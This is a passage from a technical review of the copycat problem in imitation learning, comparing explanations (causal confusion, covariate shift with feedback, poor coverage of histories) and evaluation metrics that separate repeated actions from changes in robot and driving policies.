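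On Hopper, a network given only the expert's previous nine actions predicted the next one with an error of 8.60 × 10⁻³. The policy that hopped better was no more accurate than this network. The plain clone hopped worse but predicted the expert's actions far more accurately than the network, so it must have used the joint positions for more than recovering past actions and was not purely copying. Even a large gain in accuracy over a network given only past actions therefore does not ensure that such a policy will perform well when it controls the robot by itself.

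The adversary worked as intended. A network given the new policy's features and the current action predicted the previous action with an error of 5.97 × 10⁻³, no better than the 5.00 × 10⁻³ it achieved from the current action alone. An adversary that was not conditioned on the current action raised the held-out error further, to 14.62 × 10⁻³, and the policy trained with it earned less reward.

The full method, with both adversary and bottleneck, earned 1,086 on Hopper, against 1,780 for the expert. An appendix to the paper gives a smaller gap in held-out error on Hopper (4.9 × 10⁻³ for plain cloning and 8.7 × 10⁻³ for the full method) but doesn't explain why it differs from the figures above. The direction of the gap is the same. On all six robots, the full method had a higher held-out error than plain cloning and earned more reward. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the errors differed by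 only 3% to 4%.

Some of the gain came from the bottleneck rather than from removing the previous action. The bottleneck alone raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 473, and on HalfCheetah it did as well as the full method, 1,260 against 1,250. Humanoid showed that copying was only one of the obstacles. The full method made the policy there much less predictable, but the reward rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, earned more than the full method in every task given enough queries, though on Humanoid even 500,000 queries brought it only to 812.

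### Noisy experts, recurrent networks and images

One of the paper's reviewers thought the experts were too "clean", since human demonstrations are often noisy and imperfect. Wen and colleagues then made new demonstrations in which the expert took a random action 10% of the time. Rewards fell for every method, and their method's advantage became uncertain. On HalfCheetah, their method earned 154 (standard deviation 82) and plain cloning earned 97 (standard deviation 29). On Reacher, the rewards were −61 and −68. The ranges overlapped on both tasks.

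Another reviewer asked why the study had not tried recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and might discourage copying without an adversary because they can pass only limited information from one step to the next. Recurrence didn't discourage copying. A recurrent clone earned about the same reward as the ordinary one on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and much less on Ant (−311 against 1,750).

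A third objection was that Wen and colleagues had made the tasks partially observable artificially, by deleting velocities, and had worked almost entirely with short lists of joint positions, whereas driving policies have to deal with images. In reply, they tested two Atari games, using a separate network to compress each image. In Enduro, their method scored 27, compared with 24 for plain cloning and 52 for the expert. In UpNDown, the scores were 54, 50 and 64. In a third game, Pong, they saw no copycat problem in clones with a history, and they conceded that past actions are not always easier to infer than the next one. They wrote in the published paper that the improvement on images was not yet significant, and they left the problem open for image-based control.

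The reviewers nevertheless agreed that Wen and colleagues' reply had addressed their major concerns, and recommended acceptance. The evidence for copying is therefore strong for simulated robots with clean experts and joint positions as input. For driving from images, the evidence in 2020 was mostly that earlier studies had found that policies given past observations scored better on recordings but drove worse.

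### A copying problem in robot corrections

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, place the inertia and copycat problems in one family and call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They write that each instance has needed either its own fix or the burdensome remedy of asking an expert during training.

They also describe a new variant of the shortcut. A large model proposes an action for a robot arm, and a human operator takes over when the proposal is not good enough. From these takeovers, a small network learns a correction, the operator's action minus the proposed one. Suppose the large model proposes moving 10 millimeters and the operator moves 12, so the correction is 2. If the small network receives the proposal as an input, it can simply subtract the 10, which cancels the proposal. It then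 has to learn the operator's whole movement of 12 millimeters from the camera images, using only a handful of takeovers, in the situations where the large model failed.

Guo and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction in this way is the same problem as cloning the operator's whole action. More data therefore can't remove the shortcut. They avoid it by leaving the proposal out of the small network's inputs. On a real plug-insertion task, their complete system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human corrections.

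Deleting an input thus seems to have been enough here, although it is not enough for a policy that sees two successive frames. Wen and colleagues' second condition suggests why. The small network receives the same camera images that the large model uses to compute its proposal, so in principle it could still recover the proposal. But it would have to reproduce the large model's computation, which is much harder than comparing two frames.

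## Three explanations of why copying fails in use

The policies in the previous section predicted the expert's actions well on recordings but did badly once their own actions determined their next inputs. Researchers give three explanations. De Haan and colleagues blame causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, blame covariate shift with feedback, in which the policy's errors feed into its later inputs. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, blame poor coverage, because the demonstrations contain few of the histories a robot can encounter. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice on whether to collect more demonstrations, query the expert or change the inputs.

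### Causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues give the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well. The first learns to brake when the light is on, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes.

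Their argument starts from the fact that only some of what the expert sees causes the action. A pedestrian on the road makes the driver brake, but the brake light doesn't. The previous state and action influence what is on both the road and the dashboard, so the light can correlate with braking without affecting the driver. Behavior cloning learns correlations without distinguishing the ones that reflect a cause. As with any shortcut, held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake. But when the policy drives, its own past actions determine whether the light is on, so the light no longer indicates what an expert would do, while a pedestrian still does.

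Behavior cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of the expert's action *A* given an observed state *X*. To act well in new situations, a policy needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability that the expert would take the action if someone set the state to *X*. These can differ because a lit brake light predicts braking, but turning the light on by hand would not make anyone brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can correctly predict the expert's action under all such interventions only if it has identified the action's true causes.

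To test their explanation, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill, the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action was an extra input number in MountainCar and Hopper, and a symbol on the screen in the games. Comparison policies had the same networks and demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the extra number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original images in the games.

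All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the rewards of the comparison policies approached the expert's. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action lowered both the held-out loss and the reward. Wen and colleagues later saw no copycat problem in Pong when policies received only successive frames, so the symbol on the screen probably made copying easier than ordinary images do.

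De Haan and colleagues then tried to find the true causes. A policy with *n* input variables has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets of causes. They trained one network to handle every set by hiding a random selection of variables at each training step and giving the network an input that marked which ones were hidden. They still had to find out which set to use.

Recordings alone could not show which variables caused the expert's action. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with that action, and the previous action shared 0.65 bits. A standard test for causes checks whether a variable still shares information with the expert's action once the preceding state and action are known. All three variables then shared less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out all of them. It fails because the preceding state and action fully determine the car's position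 and speed, which therefore add no information.

They therefore turned to interventions. In one version, they ran the policy with different sets of variables visible and used the total reward of each run to estimate which variables to keep. In another, they found the states where the policy's actions differed most between sets and asked the expert what to do there. Both versions found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and the reward-based version needed only tens of runs. In the games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 variables. Reward-based interventions then improved the policies in all three games, but asking the expert did not help.

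This method works best when no input variable mixes causes with non-causes. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The method also requires either rewards or an expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither. The experimenter chooses the system's starting state, which is usually possible, and uses the results to decide which variables to hide. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert, and they apply it to two small control tasks.

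Spencer and colleagues object that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no true confounder, because all the variables are observed, so $p(A \mid X)$ and $p(A \mid do(X))$ are the same. With unlimited demonstrations that cover every situation, and a model that can represent the expert, behavior cloning would recover the expert's policy. They therefore attribute cloning's failures to limited data or an inadequate model. They used stronger optimization and other kinds of model to repeat experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', and report reasonable results.

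The traffic light example illustrates this objection. In a recording with 60 red frames and 40 green ones, the light and the driver's previous action point to different actions in only one of the 100 frames, when the driver sets off. A model must use the light to predict that frame correctly, so it is the only frame with the information needed to tell the cause from the correlate. De Haan and colleagues' results fit the objection wherever more demonstrations closed the gap. Where the gap stayed open, their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting mistake about causes from a shortage of data.

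### Covariate shift with feedback

According to Spencer and colleagues, the problem starts with an ordinary mistake. Every action affects the next input, either through the environment or because the policy receives its previous action directly. Suppose the policy is driving a car and brakes by mistake. Its previous action is now braking, which was almost always followed by more braking in the recordings, so the policy brakes again. The previous action predicted the next one reliably when the expert produced it, but it is also the input that the policy's mistakes change most directly. The same can happen with any input that the policy's mistakes alter, whether or not that input influenced the expert.

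Ross and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert meets, *T* the number of steps, and *J* the expected total cost of a run, in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of *T* because the policy can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each. It has the other because a mistake may lead to situations that no demonstration contains, where the policy may be wrong at every remaining step. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and *T* is 100, the expected number of mistakes on a recording is 0.1, but the upper bound in use is 10. Doubling *T* doubles the expected mistakes on a recording and quadruples the bound.

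Reliance on the previous output can produce this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a model trained with teacher forcing predicts each output from the previous one and errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it runs by itself and there are only two possible outputs, one mistake can make all the later ones wrong until another mistake happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is then:

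$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. On a recording, the same model would make 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 1 in 1,000.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, slows this growth by collecting the expert's answers in the situations that the learner reaches. An engineer first clones a policy from ordinary demonstrations, then runs it, sometimes letting the expert take over, and records the situations that come up. The expert labels each one with the right action. The engineer adds these labeled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. At the traffic light, a car following the copying rule would stay stopped after the light turned green, and the expert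 would label each of those frames "throttle". The data would then contain many frames, instead of only one, in which the previous action was the brake and the right action was the throttle.

Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only linearly if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, *T* = 100 and *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

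This assumes that *u* stays small, which holds if the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps. A driver can easily make up for a slightly late start, but if one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, no later action helps. In that case *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$ again. $\varepsilon$ may also be higher than on the demonstrations alone, because a policy trained with DAgger has to fit the situations it reaches by mistake as well as those the expert meets.

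Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough demonstrations bring $\varepsilon$ down to zero and plain cloning works. In the hard regime, the model cannot match the expert exactly, and its mistakes lead to situations that the expert never visits. The demonstrations don't show how to recover from these, so someone has to ask the expert. They call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. Here the model also cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every situation that the learner reaches, if only rarely.

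In the Goldilocks regime, *C* is a limit on how many times more often the learner is in any situation than the expert. Plain cloning then makes at most $TCu\varepsilon$ extra mistakes, or $T^2\varepsilon$ if that is smaller. In the recording with 60 red and 40 green frames, there is one frame where the driver has just braked and faces a green light. The copying rule is in that situation for 40 frames, so *C* is 40. With *T* = 100, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and *u* = 1, the bound is 40 mistakes, which is the number the rule makes.

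Spencer and colleagues propose a remedy, ALICE, which uses a simulator to find out which situations the policy reaches. One version then gives more weight to demonstrations of situations the policy meets more often than the expert does. The frame in which the driver sets off would count 40 times as much, raising the copying rule's weighted error from 1% to 40%. With accurate weights, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's again grows linearly with *T*, without any further questions to the expert. So far this advantage is theoretical, because plain cloning did so well on their benchmarks that ALICE had little room to improve on it.

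In Spencer and colleagues' experiments, policies cloned from 25 demonstrations earned nearly as much reward as the expert: 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper, and 5,349 against 5,496 on the walking robot Walker2d. Wen and colleagues' clones had done far worse on the same two robots, but without access to velocities. Spencer and colleagues point out that a problem is no longer in the easy regime when part of the state is hidden, and that hiding it often adds substantial covariate shift. Their good results are therefore weak evidence about policies that have to infer motion from a history.

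The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound depends on how often a policy errs, but not on which inputs it uses. The copy baseline and the responsive model compared earlier had almost the same error rate on a recording, so the bound is about the same for both, but the responsive model was right far more often when acting alone. De Haan and colleagues observe that cloning has worked in several practical problems despite covariate shift, and argue that causal confusion is often what makes the shift harmful. To predict which policies will fail, we need to know which inputs they use as well as how errors accumulate.

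### Poor coverage of histories

Since these two explanations appeared, diffusion policies have become common in robot learning. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a series of actions that suits the observations. It usually predicts a block of future actions at once, a practice called action chunking. Sobol Mark and colleagues examined whether such policies still fail when they receive a history.

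They argue that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, while demonstrations by skilled operators cover only a narrow range of them. For example, a robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to a cup of coffee may miss the spoon several times. Its history then looks unlike any demonstration, even though it is at a stage of the task that the demonstrations include. The policy may have learned to recognize that stage from incidental features of the demonstrations, such as a smooth first grasp, which are missing from its own run. The previous action is one of many features that can play this role.

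Sobol Mark and colleagues built three simulated tasks that require memory. In one, a robot puts two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then presses a button. In the other two, it enters a password. The researchers compared policies that had a window of past observations with an oracle, a policy that is given the fact it would otherwise have to remember, such as the number of lemons already in the bowl. The policies with a history performed far worse than the oracle, although their performance did not collapse as earlier studies had led the researchers to expect.

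Long action chunks partly explain why the policies didn't collapse. In one password task, the robot enters 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so the policy has to track how many buttons it has pressed. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to read this number from the policy's internal features. It worked well on held-out demonstrations, whether the policy predicted 10 or 50 actions at a time. On the policy's own runs, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high as on the demonstrations with chunks of 10, and 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50.

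Shorter chunks also made the policy with a history much worse at the task, but hardly affected the oracle. A policy that predicted 50 actions and carried out only 10 before predicting again still did much better than one trained to predict 10. So at least part of the benefit of longer chunks came from learning to predict further ahead, rather than from acting longer between predictions. One reason may be that 50 actions usually include some changes of movement, which a policy cannot predict by repeating its last action.

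Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the policy's image encoder to predict the number of presses directly, which is exactly what the policy has to remember. This improved accuracy on held-out demonstrations. But on the policy's own runs, accuracy in predicting the number of presses fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of buttons pressed in the right order fell from about 56% to 19%. The encoder had apparently learned to infer the number from details that were reliable only in the demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, not the architecture or the training objective. That conclusion is broad for a test of one extra objective on one task, although this objective should have helped about as much as any could.

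Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), replaces the full history with a few keyframes, which are images of moments that matter for the task. About once a second, a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) checks whether an event has just happened, such as the robot picking up a mug. The policy receives the current observation and the keyframes found so far, so two runs that differ only in fumbled grasps can have similar inputs. Because the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, the policy receives no keyframes from the last three seconds during training.

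The table gives their results on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. It includes past-token prediction, an earlier method that also trains the policy to predict past actions. The figures are success rates, except for the stacking puzzle, where they are the average share of the task the robot completed.

| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes (BPP) |
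|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap the mug in a coffee machine for another | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart a stack of three pieces and rebuild it | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Keyframes gave the best result in every task, but some of the margins are small and come from few runs. The drawer search had 18 runs per method, and in the stacking puzzle BPP and past-token prediction each completed the whole task only twice in 18 runs. A person also has to specify the important events for each task in advance.

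In two of the four tasks, the robot did worse with a plain history than with no history. In the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. Sobol Mark and colleagues describe this as replaying the demonstrations regardless of the current observation, which closely resembles copying.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found plain histories less harmful. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, mostly in simulation, varying the task, amount of data, network and history length. The network made a large difference. One design from earlier work on long histories largely failed, but another that lets the policy attend to each past step separately often did well. With that second design and 100 demonstrations, a real robot achieved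 a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task using a plain history of 92 steps. The robot and its surroundings differed from those of Sobol Mark and colleagues, so this isn't an exact replication.

Agarwal and colleagues also suspect that policies with long histories fail mainly at handling objects rather than remembering. In one task, a robot pushes a block to the center and later back to the side it came from. When trained on few demonstrations, policies with long histories often failed to complete the pushes, but when they did, they usually chose the correct side. This doesn't refute the coverage explanation, because the comparison leaves out runs that failed before the block reached either side, and the policy may have failed at remembering in those too.

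### Policies that depend too little on the past

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that diffusion policies may even have the opposite of the copycat problem. They measured predictability on three simulated tasks much as Wen and colleagues had, but with a network that received only the last action. They divided this network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's actions. A ratio above 1 means that the policy is more predictable than the expert, as a copying policy would be. Older regression policies, which output a single estimate of the right action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios of about 0.01 to 0.1.

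Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, but the ratio only measures how predictable a policy's actions are. A diffusion policy picks its actions at random from a range of plausible ones, so it may move less predictably than the expert even if it takes past actions into account.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output both future actions and those from the period its history covers. The policy therefore has to retain the information that Wen and colleagues' adversary was meant to remove. With this training, the ratio rose to about the expert's level. On four real tasks that require memory, the average success rate was 70%, compared with 15% for policies without a history. Policies with a history but without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four.

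When Sobol Mark and colleagues retested the method, it greatly improved on a plain history with the mugs and the stacking puzzle but helped little with the drawer search and the marshmallows, as the table shows. They suggest that predicting past actions helps only if those actions reveal what stage the task has reached. The actions reveal this in the stacking puzzle, but in the drawer search the robot pulls its arm back in the same way whether the drawer was empty or it failed to grasp the keys. In simulation, the method did about as well as a plain history on the password tasks.

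Part of the original success may have come from freezing the image encoder. Torne and colleagues trained the encoder on short histories and then froze it to save memory, and they did not regard this as a reason for the better performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the encoder did contribute to success, except in the task of pushing a block back to its side. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it reduced the score of a policy with a plain history on the password 1112134 from 55.5% to 43.5%. All of Agarwal and colleagues' policies with plain histories already predicted past actions, and some still failed, so past-token prediction is not a general cure. These results also don't establish how much of its benefit comes from better use of past actions.

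### Where the explanations predict different outcomes

If Spencer and colleagues are right, more expert data should solve the problem, provided that the policy can observe everything relevant and the model can represent the expert. If the problem is limited coverage, more data should help only as far as it contains new kinds of history, such as mistakes and recoveries. If the problem is causal confusion, there is less reason to expect more data to help, because more recordings of the same kind repeat the misleading correlation.

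Recent evidence from robot arms mostly suggests that more data helps. In Agarwal and colleagues' simulated tasks, the disadvantage of long histories shrank as demonstrations increased, and one simple lifting task showed no disadvantage even with the smallest dataset. Sobol Mark and colleagues collected up to 900 demonstrations of the mug task. Adding demonstrations at first made the policy with a plain history worse, but with enough of them it matched BPP. In driving, however, Codevilla and colleagues' extra recordings, which they suspected held mostly common behavior, sometimes made the inertia problem worse. The content of the new data therefore seems to matter as well as the amount. More data cannot help with the robot corrections that Guo and colleagues studied, because the copied input is part of the correction itself, not just a way to predict it.

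Under all three explanations, asking the expert about the learner's own situations should help, but the number of questions needed differs. A few well-chosen answers should be enough if the policy has only mistaken one variable for a cause, but it will need many more if it needs demonstrations of many unfamiliar situations. De Haan and colleagues' method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. This supports causal confusion in tasks where the experimenters had added a single misleading variable, but it is weaker evidence for policies that work from images, since the same kind of question did not help in the Atari games. Sobol Mark and colleagues did not test DAgger, although adding expert answers from the policy's own runs would directly test their explanation.

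The explanations differ less about hidden causes. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren, but the recording has no sound. The driver's previous braking is evidence of a siren, so a policy that copies it will predict the driver's actions well. When the policy drives, however, the previous action is its own and gives no evidence of a siren. Spencer and colleagues accept that de Haan and colleagues are right about such cases, and that the policy would perform poorly even with unlimited data. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a complete condition for when behavior cloning can match the expert's performance, based on a diagram of which variables influence which.

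In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) study hidden causes that are measured only imperfectly. An expert driver may adjust the braking to how slippery the road is, while the learner has only noisy readings such as wheel slip. These readings are useful as long as conditions stay the same. But in a car with differently calibrated sensors, the same reading indicates a different amount of grip, and more demonstrations from the original car don't correct the error. Bo and Ghassami instead look for the action the expert would take most often in a given visible state, across all the hidden conditions. Their method held up better than cloning when conditions changed in partly simulated patient data. However, a policy that uses only the visible state cannot match the expert in every hidden condition, so on the slippery road it would brake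 as if the grip were typical.

DAgger would at least teach a policy not to treat its own braking as a sign of a siren, because the expert would often label frames where the policy brakes as "throttle". But the policy would still have no way to detect the siren. Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding part of the state can quickly make a task unsolvable even for DAgger.

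## Metrics that separate repeats from changes

A policy that copies the previous action makes its errors on a recording at the steps where the action changes, whatever causes the copying. Evaluators can score these steps separately in several ways. A useless model can score well on any one of these metrics, so it helps to compute them all on the same recording.

In a 31-frame example, a driver brakes for 8 frames, uses the throttle for 10, brakes for 7 and uses the throttle for 6. With frames numbered from 0, the pedal changes at frames 8, 18 and 25. The first frame has no predecessor, which leaves 27 repeats and 3 changes to score, so *p* is 0.1.

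Three models predict the pedal in each frame, and their inputs include the driver's true past actions, as in any open-loop test. The copier predicts the driver's previous pedal. The responsive model makes two mistakes. It predicts the brake in frame 17, one frame before the driver brakes, and it misses the change in frame 25. The always-change model predicts the pedal the driver did not use in the previous frame.

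### Accuracy, precision and recall

Let $a_t$ be the recorded action and $\hat a_t$ the prediction. Accuracy on repeat steps (*R*) and on change steps (*C*) are:

$$R = \frac{\#\{t : \hat a_t = a_t,\ a_t = a_{t-1}\}}{\#\{t : a_t = a_{t-1}\}} \qquad C = \frac{\#\{t : \hat a_t = a_t,\ a_t \neq a_{t-1}\}}{\#\{t : a_t \neq a_{t-1}\}}$$

A model predicts a change when $\hat a_t \neq a_{t-1}$. Precision is the share of predicted changes that fall on real change steps, and recall is the share of real change steps where the model predicts a change. F1 is their harmonic mean. The last row of the table gives the share of correct predictions among steps where the driver changed action or the model predicted a change.

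| Metric | Copier | Responsive model | Always-change model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all steps | 90% | 93% | 10% |
| Accuracy on repeat steps (*R*) | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Accuracy on change steps (*C*) | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Precision for changes | undefined | 67% | 10% |
| Recall for changes | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| F1 for changes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy where either one changes | 0% | 50% | 10% |

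With only two pedals, the always-change model gets every change right, because switching from one means choosing the other. An evaluator who looked only at change steps would rank it first, so *C* should be reported with *R*. With more than two actions, recall and *C* can differ. A model may correctly predict a change but choose the wrong new action, which counts toward recall but not toward *C*.

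A model that always copies the previous action never predicts a change, so its precision on changes is undefined. If evaluators average precision over many recordings and drop the undefined values, they drop exactly the recordings on which a model copied at every step.

Steps without any change can greatly inflate a score, as Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*. They tested a public model from D2E, an earlier project that trained on recordings of computer use, by comparing its predicted key presses and clicks with real ones in six games, in bins of 50 milliseconds. When they counted only bins with an event in the recording or the prediction, the model matched 16.11% of them for the keyboard and 26.15% for mouse buttons. When they also counted the empty bins as correct, the same predictions scored 69.78% and 96.04%.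 These increases imply that roughly 64% of the keyboard bins and 95% of the mouse-button bins were empty.

Zhou and colleagues treat held keys as a separate quantity from presses and releases. F1 can be misleading for held keys, because a key held for 20 frames gives a model 20 chances to be right, and only one of them is the press. Malyshau's Quake model predicts held keys. Its F1 on held-out recordings rose from 0.588 to between 0.597 and 0.600 with longer training, more varied training samples or more frames of visual history. None of the three changes clearly improved its play, though Malyshau tested each in only four episodes.

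### Scores relative to the past alone

Accuracy of 93% means little until we know that copying scores 90%. A relative score builds the copy baseline into the number:

$$S = \frac{A - A_{\text{copy}}}{1 - A_{\text{copy}}}$$

*S* is 0 for copying and 1 for a perfect model. Since the copy baseline makes one error per change, *S* equals one minus the model's errors per change. The responsive model makes two errors over three changes, so it scores 0.33. But *S* doesn't measure where the errors fall. A model that catches half the changes and raises one false alarm for each change it catches scores 0, the same as the copier. *S* is also undefined on a recording without changes and unstable on one with very few, so evaluators should pool recordings before dividing.

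If a model outputs probabilities, we can measure how much it gains over a second model that sees only past actions:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{q(a_t \mid \tilde o_t)}{r(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})}$$

*q* is the probability the model assigns to the recorded action given its observation history, and *r* is the probability the past-only model assigns to that action. In the example, suppose the past-only model gives repetition a probability of 0.9 at every step, and each of the three models gives 0.9 to the pedal it predicts. The copier then gains nothing, because it assigns the same probabilities as the past-only model. A copier that gave repetition a probability of 1 would do infinitely worse at the first change, because it would give the recorded action a probability of 0.

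The value of *G* depends on how good the past-only model is. Suppose a traffic light changes every 30 seconds and *r* receives only the last action. A policy that can infer how long the car has been standing will gain over *r* by counting the seconds, even if it never uses the color of the light. The past-only model's input should therefore include as much of the past as the policy can infer.

Forecasters have long scaled errors by those of a copying rule. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another Look at Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), partly because percentage errors break down when the true value is zero:

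$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} |a_t - \hat a_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} |a_i - a_{i-1}|}$$

The denominator of MASE is the average error that copying makes on the *n* training values, so a score below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than that. MASE doesn't need a threshold for what counts as a change, which makes it convenient for steering angles. In the table, brake is coded as 0 and throttle as 1, and the denominator is computed from the same 30 steps that are scored, so MASE equals 1 − *S*.

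| Metric | Copier | Responsive model | Always-change model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to copying (*S*) | 0 | 0.33 | −8 |
| Gain over past actions (*G*), bits per step | 0 | 0.11 | −2.54 |
| MASE | 1 | 0.67 | 9 |

A model can beat copying on MASE without responding to anything. If a driver's hand trembles at random around a fixed steering angle, copying repeats the last tremble and fails to predict the next one. If the trembles are normally distributed and independent from frame to frame, always predicting the fixed angle gives a MASE of 0.71.

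### Delay and whole segments

For a driving policy, it often matters less whether it changes in exactly the right frame than how late it is. If the driver changes at step *c*, the onset delay is the number of steps until the model first outputs the driver's new action:

$$D_c = \min\{k \ge 0 : \hat a_{c+k} = a_c\}$$

On the recording, the average onset delay is 0.33 frames for the responsive model, 0 for the always-change model and 1 for the copier. At 20 frames per second, the copier appears to react within 50 milliseconds, faster than any driver could, because it receives the driver's new action from the log. Onset delay is therefore informative only if the model doesn't receive the expert's actions after the change, as in a closed-loop test or when it predicts a whole block of actions at once.

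Average delay also leaves out the changes that a model misses altogether. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies that control a simulated robot arm and output 20 actions, or two seconds of movement, from each observation. Their method first estimates when the movement will change within those two seconds and feeds this estimate to the policy. When they replaced the estimate with zeros, the gripper's average delay in opening or closing on new demonstrations rose only from 0.29 to 0.36 steps, but the share of switches that the policy missed rose from 4.1% to 15.6%.

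Average accuracy has a related problem in video action labeling. In a cooking video, "stir" may last for a thousand frames and "add salt" for twenty, so a frame-by-frame average depends mostly on the stirring frames. *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection* (Lea et al., 2017) scores whole segments instead. A predicted segment counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with a real segment, divided by the span the two cover together, reaches a threshold such as 50%. F1 over segments gives long and short actions the same weight and penalizes a model that breaks one action into many pieces.

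This works for video labels because the model receives the video but not the true label of the previous frame. But if we apply it to the open-loop predictions in the example, the copier gets a perfect score. Its segments are the driver's segments shifted by one frame, and each overlaps the original by at least 75%.

The score becomes useful once the models continue from their own outputs. The copier then produces one 30-frame segment of braking, and the always-change model produces 30 one-frame segments. Both score 0% at the 50% threshold, although each gets about half of its frames right. The responsive model still scores 100% if its outputs depend on the road and not on its own last action.

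The threshold also allows long delays in long segments. If a driver holds the throttle for 30 seconds, a model could start predicting throttle 15 seconds late and still pass.

### Why a good model can miss most changes

We expect a copier to have a low *C*, but a model that reads the scene perfectly can have one too. Suppose that after a light turns green, the driver presses the throttle in one of the next five frames, each equally likely. If the driver hasn't pressed it yet, the probability of pressing it is 1/5 in the first frame, then 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1.

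A perfectly calibrated model assigns exactly these probabilities. If it outputs the likelier action, it predicts "stay" in the first three frames and "go" in the fifth, with a tie in the fourth. Its accuracy on change steps is 20% if it breaks the tie with "stay", because it is then right only when the driver takes five frames, and 40% if it breaks the tie with "go", because it is then also right when the driver takes four. No model with the same information can have a higher overall accuracy.

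The relative score *S* also has a ceiling. If the model stays in the fourth frame, it makes an error unless the driver waits until the fifth, which averages 0.8 errors per change. If it goes in the fourth frame, it makes an error when the driver moves in any of the first three frames and raises a false alarm when the driver waits until the fifth, which also averages 0.8. The copy baseline makes one error per change, so *S* cannot exceed 0.2.

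With a window of *n* frames, *S* can be at most 1/*n*, and *C* is 1/*n* or 2/*n*. If a driver's reaction time varies over half a second, *n* is 10 at 20 frames per second, so an ideal model would predict only 10% or 20% of the changes.

The model could raise *C* to 100% by predicting "go" from the moment the light changes. But it would then make two false alarms per change, on average, before the driver goes.

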